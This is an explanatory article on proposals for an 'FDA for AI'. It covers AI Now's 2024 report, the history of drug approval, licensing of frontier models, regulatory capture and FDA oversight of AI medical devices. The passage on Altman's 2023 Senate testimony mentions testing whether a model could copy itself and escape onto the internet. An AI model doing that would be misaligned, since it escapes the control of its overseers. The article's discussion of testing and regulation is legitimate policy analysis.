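# The FDA as a model for AI regulation: AI Now's "Lessons from the FDA for AI" and the licensing of frontier models

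## What does the FDA do, and why has it become a model for regulating AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It also regulates medical devices, food, cosmetics and products that emit radiation. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, FDA-regulated goods account for 20 per cent of American consumer spending. Since Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), several lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that the government treat some AI systems as it treats new drugs, with officials reviewing the evidence before the product is released. The idea is usually called "an FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the technology industry, examined it in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), without taking a position on whether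 the country needs a new agency.

The comparison is mostly with the FDA's work on medicines. The agency also reviews medical devices that contain AI, but under separate rules.

### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new medicine begins as a compound in a laboratory. Researchers test it in animals to learn how toxic it is and how much of it a body tolerates. Pew's *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) estimates that about 5,000 to 10,000 compounds drop out for every drug that wins approval.

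The FDA's control over a drug starts years before the company can sell it. Before giving the drug to anyone, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal data, details of manufacture and a written plan for each trial. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research, a team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then has 30 days to review the application. The team can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the trial's design.

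Trials in people come in three phases. The FDA gives these approximate figures:

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What researchers want to know | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy, further side effects | 33% |
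| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether patients benefit, rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through them. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* estimates that getting from early laboratory discovery to approval takes 8.5 years on average.

Before a trial begins, the company and FDA staff agree on its *end points*, the outcomes by which they will judge the drug, so that the company cannot pick out the flattering results afterwards. When an end point would take years to observe, the FDA may accept a surrogate, a quicker measure that tracks it. AI Now gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can confirm sooner than they can confirm remission.

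If the results are good, the company files a new drug application. For decades the FDA expected two convincing trials, and some of its web pages still tell companies so. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that this was a practice and not a legal requirement, because the statute has allowed one good trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial would be the default, which changed the standard that an AI regulator modeled on the FDA would copy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft rules that followed.

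The reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. They consider its safety together with its *efficacy*, meaning whether it does what its maker says it does, because a side effect that nobody would accept in a hay fever tablet may be tolerable in a drug for a lethal cancer. Review usually takes 10 to 12 months, although the agency is piloting a scheme to cut this to one or two months for favoured products. In 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 letters declining to approve 18 others as they stood. It approved 39 of the 46 at the first attempt, but that 85 per cent doesn't measure an applicant's chances, because it leaves out every drug that failed. Far fewer drugs are refused at this stage than fail in trials, probably in part because companies know what evidence the FDA will want and drop weak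 candidates before filing.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. It controls what the label says and how the company may promote the drug to doctors and the public, though a doctor may still prescribe it for something else ("off label").

Even a trial of 3,000 people can miss a rare side effect, so the FDA keeps monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. This *post-market surveillance* is partly passive, relying on reports of harm from doctors, insurers and drug companies, and partly active, with staff searching electronic health records for patterns. Companies may also run Phase 4 trials with several thousand patients. If a serious danger appears, the drug can come off the market, and injured patients can sue. But once a drug is approved, the company no longer needs the FDA's permission to sell it and has revenue to defend. AI Now found that the agency has markedly less power at this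 stage and a markedly worse record of using it well.

### How disasters built these powers

None of this came from a single design. Congress added it in pieces, mostly after people had died.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed newspaper and magazine exposés of dangerous ingredients in "patent medicines". The law mainly regulated labels. According to the AI Now Institute, officials could act against false claims but had far less power over the product itself.

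In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, mainly for children with strep throat. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and the company shipped 633 crates. *Certified Safe* recounts that nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. The FDA assigned nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining elixir. More than 100 people died, most of them children.

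In response, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This shifted much of the *burden of proof* (the duty to produce the evidence, and to lose if it is missing) onto the maker. The shift was incomplete because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, even if nobody had had time to review the application. The Act also did not require companies to show that a drug worked.

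Thalidomide exposed both gaps. Companies abroad had been selling it since the 1950s as a sedative with few side effects, and an American manufacturer applied to the FDA in the autumn of 1960. Tutt calls the clinical testing "almost comically slipshod". It included no controlled trials. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. During the delay, it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with disabilities. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States, where the company had already handed out tens of thousands of doses. The 1938 law allowed this because it let doctors try a new drug on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment.

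No premarket test that the FDA had demanded revealed the birth defects. Kelsey asked for evidence the company did not have, and while the company was looking for it, the harm came to light elsewhere.

In 1962 the Kefauver–Harris amendments required companies to get the FDA's approval for a new drug, where previously they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. Congress also gave the agency 180 days instead of 60, made the rules on experiments with patients much stricter, and required makers to prove efficacy in controlled trials. The efficacy rule was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which was unsafe but did work as a sedative. Under the old system, the public bore the risk if officials didn't find a drug's flaw in time. Under the new one, doubt or delay keeps a drug off the market until the proof is good enough, which hurts the company and any patients the drug would have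 helped.

Later laws changed how the FDA is funded and how much it discloses. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviews, which raises concerns about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator is swayed towards the interests of the industry it oversees. A 2007 act requires the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals and companies to share some of their own data. Refusals remained largely hidden until September 2025, when the agency began releasing its rejection letters.

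### What approval is, and what it is not

Most admirers of the FDA have in mind its power of *premarket approval*, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and given permission. Other kinds of control often have similar names, and imagining the same drug under each helps to distinguish them.

Under registration, the company would only have to tell the government that the drug exists and who makes it. Under certification, an organization, often a private one, would attest that the drug meets a published standard, and the law might or might not require the certificate for sale. With liability alone, the company could sell the drug at once, and a patient who fell ill could sue but would have to show that the drug was the cause. A licence for a firm or person, such as a nuclear plant operator or a pharmacist, covers whatever the holder does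 within its terms, so the regulator need not examine every product.

Lawyers divide these rules into *ex ante* regulation, which applies before release, and *ex post* regulation, which applies after harm has occurred. The labels agencies use are less precise. As *Certified Safe* describes it, the Federal Aviation Administration's "type certification" of a new aircraft is full approval, because the maker runs agreed tests and cannot sell the aircraft until the regulator accepts the results. In debates about AI, "licensing" has come to mean any legal requirement to have government permission before training or releasing a model, whether the permission applies to the developer or to the model.

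### The proposal to copy it

Tutt, then a lawyer at the Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, focused on machine learning, in which programmers train a system on examples instead of writing out its rules. Such systems fail in ways that their makers cannot foresee or easily explain. When IBM's Watson computer played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why.

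Tutt expected the courts to handle this kind of harm badly. Suppose a hiring algorithm turns away too many women. The cause might be a programmer's mistake, skewed training data, prejudice in society that the data recorded, or chance, and a plaintiff could find it nearly impossible to show which. Blame might also be spread among the firm that wrote the code, another that sold the data and a customer who adapted the result. Tutt therefore wanted a federal agency with powers ranging from setting standards and requiring disclosure to premarket approval for the most opaque and dangerous algorithms. Most algorithms would escape scrutiny. But the manufacturer of a self-driving car might have to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the agency might approve a driving system for highways only. Tutt would also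 have allowed penalties for off-label use, which went further than drug law.

Tutt also argued from history that Congress had repeatedly strengthened the FDA after disasters, and that with algorithms it could act before one happened. That is a fair reason not to wait, but the history doesn't show that algorithms have an equivalent of the simple toxicity test that would have stopped the elixir at the factory.

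Others made the comparison for different purposes. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called in *Wired* for FDA-style trials of the algorithms that choose what people see in their news feeds. Nitzberg was executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. According to the summary in CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), these algorithms can alter people's preferences and have fed political radicalism, so an agency should organise "digital clinical trials" before they reach billions of users. In Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz called for randomised trials of predictive algorithms to find out whether they had picked up real causes or mere correlations.

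The idea reached Congress after the success of ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government set up an agency to license AI projects above a given level of capability, with the power to revoke licences (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Under his proposal, models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check compliance. Smaller companies and open-source developers would be exempt.

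AI Now lists this testimony among the calls for an FDA for AI, but another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, brought up the FDA in that exchange. Marcus wanted developers to make a case to outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, though he acknowledged that a regulator would probably need elements of several agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows that Senator Lindsey Graham drew a comparison with permits for nuclear power plants, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, doubted that a new agency was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

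By the middle of 2023, people were using the phrase "an FDA for AI" for several different proposals. Tutt meant approval of certain algorithms for certain uses. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell were worried about news feeds, and Altman about *frontier models*, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. That year AI Now gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether the country needed an FDA for AI, and came to think the question was worded too crudely to have a useful answer. They still had to consider which of the FDA's powers to borrow, and whether to apply them to the *foundation model*, on which companies build many different products, or to the *application*, a product for a particular job such as screening job applicants.

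## What did AI Now's report conclude?

The AI Now Institute asked experts "Do we need an FDA for AI?", and many answered "No, at least not in that exact form." AI Now concluded that lawmakers should consider each of the FDA's powers separately and ask where in an AI product's development it would work. It thought the powers fit applications best, because a regulator can test a product that has a known use. For foundation models, it wanted at least mandatory documentation that covers the training data, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide.

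### The meeting and the memo

AI Now Institute's *Do we need an FDA for AI?* announced the project and gave its goal as "clear policy guidance". AI Now then held the meeting in late 2023 with an outside facilitator. In January 2024 it published ten points from the meeting in a memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* The memo lists 24 participants, counting staff and the facilitator. They included Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who has written at length on the FDA, and Frank Pasquale, author of *The Black Box Society*. AI Now's description of the group mentions no executives of drug companies or AI developers, who might have argued harder about the costs of regulation.

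In its full report, published in August 2024, AI Now sorted the FDA's functions into three groups (approval before sale, monitoring after sale, and the production of information) and compared them with existing American law and proposed AI bills. AI Now ran no experiment and collected no new data, so the conclusions are only as reliable as the participants' judgement and the literature they drew on.

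AI Now's accounts of how far the group agreed don't quite match. It wrote in the memo that participants "did not always arrive at consensus". In the report's methods section it called the same memo a "rough consensus", and in the conclusion it wrote that the group had not sought or reached consensus or clear findings. Most participants probably found the ten points acceptable, but the points are not an expert panel's verdict on a particular proposal.

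### The case the maker has to prove

American regulators mostly act on AI after it has hurt somebody. A journalist, whistleblower or outside researcher has to notice the harm, and then an agency has to find the staff to investigate. AI Now objects that this leaves the hardest work to the people with the least money, and that victims who can't attract publicity may get no redress. The largest firms can treat the fines as a running cost. Premarket approval shifts the burden of proof to the company, which can't sell its product without evidence.

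That evidence would have to cover efficacy as well as safety. AI Now argued that every AI system will do some harm, and nobody can decide whether the harm is acceptable without knowing what the system achieves. Policymakers had focused on risk and largely taken the benefits for granted. AI Now wanted developers to explain what problem a system addresses and show that it benefits society beyond profit or growth. It expected some kinds of product to fail this test altogether, since researchers often can't reproduce the results in machine-learning papers.

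The demand for efficacy is the most useful part of the report. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal concerned dangerous capabilities, and a model could have passed its tests without being good at the work customers bought it for. But efficacy is harder to define for AI than for a drug. Makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims specific enough to test, and a system that does well in controlled conditions may do badly in an office or hospital.

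AI Now criticises *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave, for similar reasons. The company usually picks the testers, the methods and the measure of success, and outsiders see little of the process. Red-teamers also look for weaknesses, so even a thorough exercise produces no evidence that the product works. This is a fair criticism of red-teaming as a substitute for approval, but a clinical-style trial would be a poor way to find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, so a regulator would probably want both.

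### Knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for

AI Now adopts Kapczynski's argument that approval rules create knowledge. People knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies will pay for a trial if they can't sell a drug without one. FDA staff then analyse the data themselves, sometimes reaching different conclusions from the company's, and the agency publishes its analysis for doctors, researchers and competitors to use. Without the rule, a company would bear the whole cost of research that might embarrass it or help its rivals.

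AI companies have similar reasons to withhold information, and in 2024 AI Now struggled even to establish which firms were building what. It therefore thought that FDA-style documentation would be a large improvement with or without an approval rule, because investigators could use the records after something went wrong. It acknowledged that the paperwork would make development more expensive and that start-ups might fear revealing secrets to bigger companies. Morten and Kapczynski's *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted* (2021) goes further, proposing that the FDA disclose confidential data on drugs and vaccines as a model for other regulators of "information-intensive industries".

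How much knowledge the rule produces depends on how much evidence the law requires. Kapczynski warned in *Dangerous Times* (2018) that the 21st Century Cures Act urged the FDA to approve drugs on less evidence without giving it significant new tools to get adequate data once they were on sale. By the same reasoning, the FDA's 2026 move to requiring one trial by default will produce less knowledge as well as less certainty.

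### Power before sale and after it

The FDA is much weaker once a drug is on sale, as recalls show. According to AI Now, as many as a thousand prescription drugs a year are subject to recall, but most recalls are voluntary, and a company can ignore the agency's request if it is willing to risk enforcement. The FDA keeps some leverage because it can bar people from the industry for illegal conduct and because drug companies need its approval for their next product.

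AI companies face no general approval requirement of this kind. Apple and Google vet the apps in their stores under their own opaque rules, and government departments set conditions for the software they buy, but companies can release all other AI products directly to customers.

Doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug the FDA has approved, and insurers can decline to pay for it. AI Now calls these checks a second line of defence for when the regulator has been too lenient. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is a good example, though not one AI Now uses. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), a critique of the FDA's funding, the agency approved Aduhelm against the advice of its expert committee, and the drug's list price was $56,000 a year. It later left the market because of poor sales and doubts about its effectiveness.

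The buyer of an AI system is often an employer, a bank or a police force, and someone else suffers from the system's mistakes. A doctor has a duty to the patient who takes the pill, but personnel staff have no comparable duty to the applicants a program rejects, many of whom never learn that a program was involved.

### A hiring tool under FDA-style rules

This example is invented and isn't AI Now's. A company wants to sell software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and claims that employers who use it will hire better workers.

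The company and the regulator first agree on end points. For efficacy, they choose the share of new hires who get a good rating after a year from supervisors who haven't seen the software's scores. Whether a worker stays for three months might serve as a surrogate end point. For safety, they compare how often the software gives high rankings to equally qualified applicants of different sexes, races and ages, and they set in advance the largest gap they will accept.

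The trial covers 1,000 vacancies. Employers fill a random half of them with the software's help and the rest as before. They must also interview some applicants whom the software ranked low, to find out whether it rejects good workers. The company then submits all the results, including any end points it missed, with a record of the training data and the earlier versions of the software.

Suppose 70 per cent of the workers hired with the software do well, against 68 per cent of the others, and the safety comparison shows no worrying gaps. A difference of two percentage points between groups of 500 could easily be due to chance. A regulator concerned only with safety would let the company sell the software, but one that followed the FDA would refuse because the company hasn't shown that it works.

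If a larger trial showed a real benefit, the regulator could approve the software only for ranking warehouse applicants. An employer who used it to choose whom to dismiss would be using it off label. The software company would have to report serious problems quickly (drug makers have 15 days to report serious and unexpected reactions), and officials would check hiring records for patterns. They couldn't rely much on complaints because applicants, unlike patients taking pills, rarely know what was used to rank them.

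### What waiting costs

A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by delaying a good one. Which error is worse depends on how likely the product is to be bad and how much harm each error would do. To continue the hiring tool example with more invented figures, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tool is bad. A bad tool would do $100 million of harm before officials got it off the market, while a good one would bring $30 million of benefit in the year that a trial takes. Assume for now that the trial costs nothing and is always right.

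- Approving at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million.
- Waiting for the trial has an expected cost of 0.8 × $30 million = $24 million.

Letting the company sell at once is slightly cheaper here. In general, if *p* is the chance that the product is bad, *H* the harm and *B* the benefit lost by waiting, waiting is better when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). With these figures the threshold is 30/130, or about 23 per cent. If a bad tool would do $300 million of harm, the threshold falls to 9 per cent and waiting is clearly better. But if the trial misses a quarter of bad tools, the expected cost of waiting in the original case rises from $24 million to $29 million.

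Nobody knows *p* when the company applies. The burden of proof determines whether the product can be sold in the meantime and who pays for the testing. Putting that burden on drug makers is easier to justify because fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials get through them, though many of the failures are useless rather than dangerous. There is no comparable figure for AI products. Requiring approval may itself lower *p*, since companies drop weak products they don't expect to get approved. On balance, the calculation supports premarket approval where harm would be large or hard to reverse, and counts against it for cheap tools whose mistakes an employer can correct the next day. AI Now makes no such estimate, but it praises the FDA's system for letting officials vary the rigour of the test with the product.

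Critics of the FDA believe that it makes the second error too often. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, complains in *FDA's Bad Medicine* of excessive approval times and of useful drugs that the agency failed to approve. The delay before patients can get a drug that would help them is usually called "drug lag." Officials have more reason to fear approving a drug too soon than too late, because everybody can see the victims of a drug that should never have been on sale, while the victims of drug lag are hard to identify.

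The objection was strongest in the 1980s. According to a drug-safety researcher in ASBMB's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?*, the FDA took 29 months to decide on a new drug application in 1987, while people were dying of AIDS and activists were demanding access to experimental treatments. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and by 2018 a decision took 10 months. Much of the lag therefore came from a shortage of staff, not from the requirement to prove that a drug works. Bio.News' *What is PDUFA*, a biotech industry article, credits the fees with getting new medicines to Americans sooner than to people in most other countries, though the industry has an interest in defending the arrangement.

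Faster review may have let more unsafe drugs onto the market. The ASBMB article cites a study in which 21 per cent of drugs approved before the fee law later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, compared with 27 per cent of those approved after it. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and better monitoring could explain some of the rise. Slower review has also prevented harm. Americans largely escaped thalidomide because an official held up the application.

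These replies don't fully answer the objection. Review usually takes a year or less, but the trials before it take several years, and hiring more reviewers does little to shorten them. AI Now concedes that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition between drug companies, but it doesn't consider the harm to patients who waited for drugs. This is the biggest gap in its account, because readers can't tell whether the benefits of the FDA's demands outweigh the harms.

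### Who pays the regulator

AI Now covers regulatory capture much more thoroughly. It reports an estimate that 65 per cent of the FDA's work depends on industry fees. The figure comes from *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, and describes only the FDA's programme for human drugs, as of 2021. The first four rows below use budget figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The last row covers only the review of drug applications and uses spending figures from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

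| What the money pays for | Fiscal year | From fees | Total | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs programme | 2021 | $1,308m | $1,997m | 65% |
| Human drugs programme | 2026 | $1,813m | $2,498m | 73% |
| Whole agency | 2021 | $2,766m | $6,050m | 46% |
| Whole agency | 2026 | $3,641m | $7,069m | 52% |
| Review of drug applications | 2025 | $1,360m | $1,759m | 77% |

So AI Now overstated the share for the agency as a whole, while the share for drugs has since risen. The report also gives the impression that an applicant's fees pay for its own reviewer, but the FDA pools the fees and aims to raise 80 per cent of them from annual charges on drugs already approved.

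The stronger complaint is that the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and the targets it must meet in return, such as how fast it makes decisions. This happens every five years, and Congress then renews the law. The current law runs to the end of fiscal 2027. Courtney Davis, a sociologist whom Demasi interviewed, calls this "the worst kind of arrangement" because companies help choose the measures by which the public judges their regulator. She would prefer funding from general taxation or a levy on drug companies.

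Staff also move between the FDA and drug companies. Demasi reports that nine of the ten FDA commissioners between 2006 and 2019 later took roles linked with drug companies, as did more than a quarter of the staff who approved cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. AI Now's example is Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as commissioner. But an agency that forbids such moves may struggle to hire experts, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

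It is harder to show that money or job prospects changed a decision. The Petrie-Flom Center article cites Elevidys, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The drug missed its main end points in a Phase 3 trial, and an FDA official approved it over the reviewers' objections. The agency restricted its use after two teenagers died of liver failure. Critics see industry influence in the approval, but an official might also overrule reviewers out of sympathy for patients with few other options. The fees also have not protected the FDA from politicians. The same article reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025.

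An AI regulator's auditors would probably also need large amounts of cloud computing to test models, and AI Now points out that the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products that the auditors would have to judge. Most of the American AI bills that AI Now examined would fund the regulator from taxes, which avoids the fee problem but leaves the agency dependent on Congress for enough money. The Federal Trade Commission, which had done most of the AI regulation so far, had a budget of $430 million in 2023. AI Now advises policymakers to assume that companies will try to influence any new agency, and to design it so that they can't set its agenda.

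### AI Now since the report

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws. Amba Kak, who had co-written the introduction to the 2024 report, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the bill offered legislators "a strange bargain", because it put funding for rural broadband at stake. An article from the same month, listed on AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page, warned that weak regulation could do as much harm as none. Sceptics of an FDA for AI had raised a similar worry before the 2023 meeting, predicting "check-box certification". The warning counts against a weak approval scheme, but it doesn't commit AI Now to a strong one, since tougher enforcement by existing agencies would also address the concern.

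## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI break down?

A drug company asks the FDA to approve one substance for one use, and the substance stays the same once it is on sale. The person who takes the drug is usually the one who stands to benefit, a batch number identifies the factory it came from, and the product is clearly a drug. AI products can differ on all of these points. Some of the differences rule out copying the FDA's methods, while others only make those methods harder to apply. The FDA has already encountered several of them while regulating medical devices that contain AI.

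### A model without a stated use

Officials can judge a blood-pressure pill by whether it lowers blood pressure, but they can't set a similar end point for a foundation model. Companies may build a tutoring program, a legal search tool and a customer-service agent on the same model, and its developer can't list the uses in advance. The AI Now Institute therefore thought it might be impossible to identify every possible harm by testing the model, so it looked to financial regulation for ideas.

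Banking supervisors look for weaknesses that could spread from one firm to many, rather than approving each loan, and they run stress tests to see which banks would fail in a crisis. Thousands of products that depend on one AI model have a similar weakness, since a fault in the model could appear in all of them at once. But AI Now doesn't specify what a stress test for AI would involve, so the comparison isn't a concrete proposal.

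Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop took the opposite view in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. They interviewed 20 experts, reviewed the literature and started from the FDA's process for Class III medical devices, the riskiest class, which includes pacemakers. They judged foundation models to be at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous.

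Under Stein and Dunlop's scheme, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document the data and the model. It would then need approval for the model, with outside auditors checking the evidence. In high-risk areas, a company building a product on the model would need a second approval for the product. Stein and Dunlop start with approval of the model because risks can most obviously multiply at that level. An agency that approved only products would encounter the same model fault in each one, and would miss it in products that needed no approval.

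"Lessons from the FDA for AI" concedes that the FDA mostly judges devices in narrow settings, so its methods may not catch unexpected capabilities or risks that spread through the economy. Regulators might have to invent exploratory tests and monitor models more closely after release.

AI Now is right that efficacy has little meaning for a model without a specified use. Its objection is weaker on safety, because a regulator can name particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and test a model for them without knowing what customers will do with it. A pass would mean only that the model didn't show those dangers in those tests, which is much less than the FDA establishes about a drug. Drug approval has a similar gap, though, when doctors prescribe off-label.

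### Approving something that keeps changing

AI companies may update a system every few weeks, and new data can alter how it behaves between updates. The FDA's device rules didn't allow for such changes either. They assume that a device will stay largely unchanged, and they generally require another submission when it changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

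In 2019 the agency proposed a way round this, the *predetermined change control plan*. In its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. For example, the maker of a program that finds lung tumours might plan to retrain it every year on new scans, and promise to release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test images. Teaching the program to find broken ribs would require a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, reports that about 10 per cent of new AI clearances had one by 2025.

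Updates are therefore a smaller obstacle than they seem, provided the manufacturer controls them and knows roughly what is coming. Both conditions may fail when the product runs on another company's foundation model, because the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule and for reasons unrelated to medicine. A contract can require the supplier to give notice or keep the old version running. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes another safeguard, a fixed test rerun every night to catch unannounced changes, which the consultancy proposed to the FDA in 2024.

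Planning is harder still for the developer of the foundation model. Stein and Dunlop propose that developers document planned and foreseeable modifications, but they also say capability jumps are sometimes unpredictable. A developer that promises to test a new model before release therefore can't say in advance what the tests will need to cover.

### Subjects and suppliers

AI Now distinguishes an AI system's *users*, who buy it, from its *subjects*, the people they use it on. Much of the information the FDA obtains from drug companies helps doctors and patients choose drugs. A job applicant usually can't choose the software an employer uses to rank applicants, and may be unable to opt out even after learning about it. Laws against deceptive marketing similarly protect employers misled by false claims about the software more than the applicants it ranked low.

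This difference is a stronger argument against labels and disclosure than against approval. An approval rule protects people who don't know they need protection, and the regulator can choose endpoints that measure effects on subjects as well as benefits to the buyer. Finding harm after release is harder. Stein and Dunlop suggest creating an ombudsman to collect complaints and requiring companies to tell affected people which foundation model an application uses.

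Even when a victim complains, the fault may be hard to trace among the several firms that Tutt described, and a foundation model adds its developer to them. Drugs have supply chains too, and the FDA regulates some suppliers of ingredients, but it concentrates on the finished product, where testing is manageable. AI Now proposes clearer records at every stage and points to an approach from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which each firm also discloses the risks it was unable to evaluate.

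A simpler solution is to hold the seller of the finished product responsible for everything in it, which gives the regulator and the victim one firm to deal with. But a small seller may be unable to get answers from a large model developer. Stein and Dunlop want the law to divide liability proportionally along the chain, which is fairer to the seller but leaves the victim to work out who did what.

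### Which companies would have to apply?

A company needs approval to market a drug, but many AI systems are never sold. A retailer that writes software to schedule its own staff doesn't sell that software, so a rule triggered by sale wouldn't cover it. A rule for everyone who develops AI would, in AI Now's example, treat Walmart as an AI company. Other firms buy a model and adjust it, and the law would have to specify how much adjustment makes them developers.

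One way to decide which AI models to regulate is by the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The order did not require them to obtain approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

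AI Now mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. The figure was the total for the whole training run. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 25,000 chips together do 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. Doing 10^26 operations every second would take 250 billion of these chips. The order had a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which may explain the error.

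AI Now also objected that the computation threshold exempted every existing system because it was set just above the largest model then in use. Developers have since trained models beyond the threshold, so this objection is out of date. AI Now's other objection was that a system's danger depends on where people use it. That is still a good objection for hiring or lending, where a small program can do as much damage as a large one. But before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much computation it will take, while nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Computation is therefore an easy way to choose which models to examine for dangerous capabilities, although a smaller model may have them too.

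For applications, it makes more sense to decide what to regulate by how it is used. The FDA does this. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the agency writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." But the Congressional Research Service notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their product counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition, including administrative programs, wellness apps and some tools that advise doctors.

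### How approval has worked for medical AI

If approval suits AI applications, it should suit medical AI particularly well, because the products have stated uses, the FDA has long experience regulating medical devices, and hospitals record what happens to patients.

The FDA has coped with the volume of AI devices. It authorised its first in 1995 and had listed 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 331 authorisations in 2025 alone. Most of the devices help radiologists read scans.

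The FDA calls only the most demanding of its three main routes "premarket approval," but a maker on any of them must wait for the agency's permission. The counts below come from IntuitionLabs (2026), which tabulated the agency's list.

| Route | AI devices | Share | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale |
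| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

Nearly all AI devices have reached the market because they resembled an earlier product. If the FDA cleared that product on thin evidence, later devices cleared for resembling it can have the same weakness.

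Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, published trial results for 12, and only three trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy or another surrogate. The search relied on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries, so it would have missed unregistered studies and perhaps some that independent researchers ran later.

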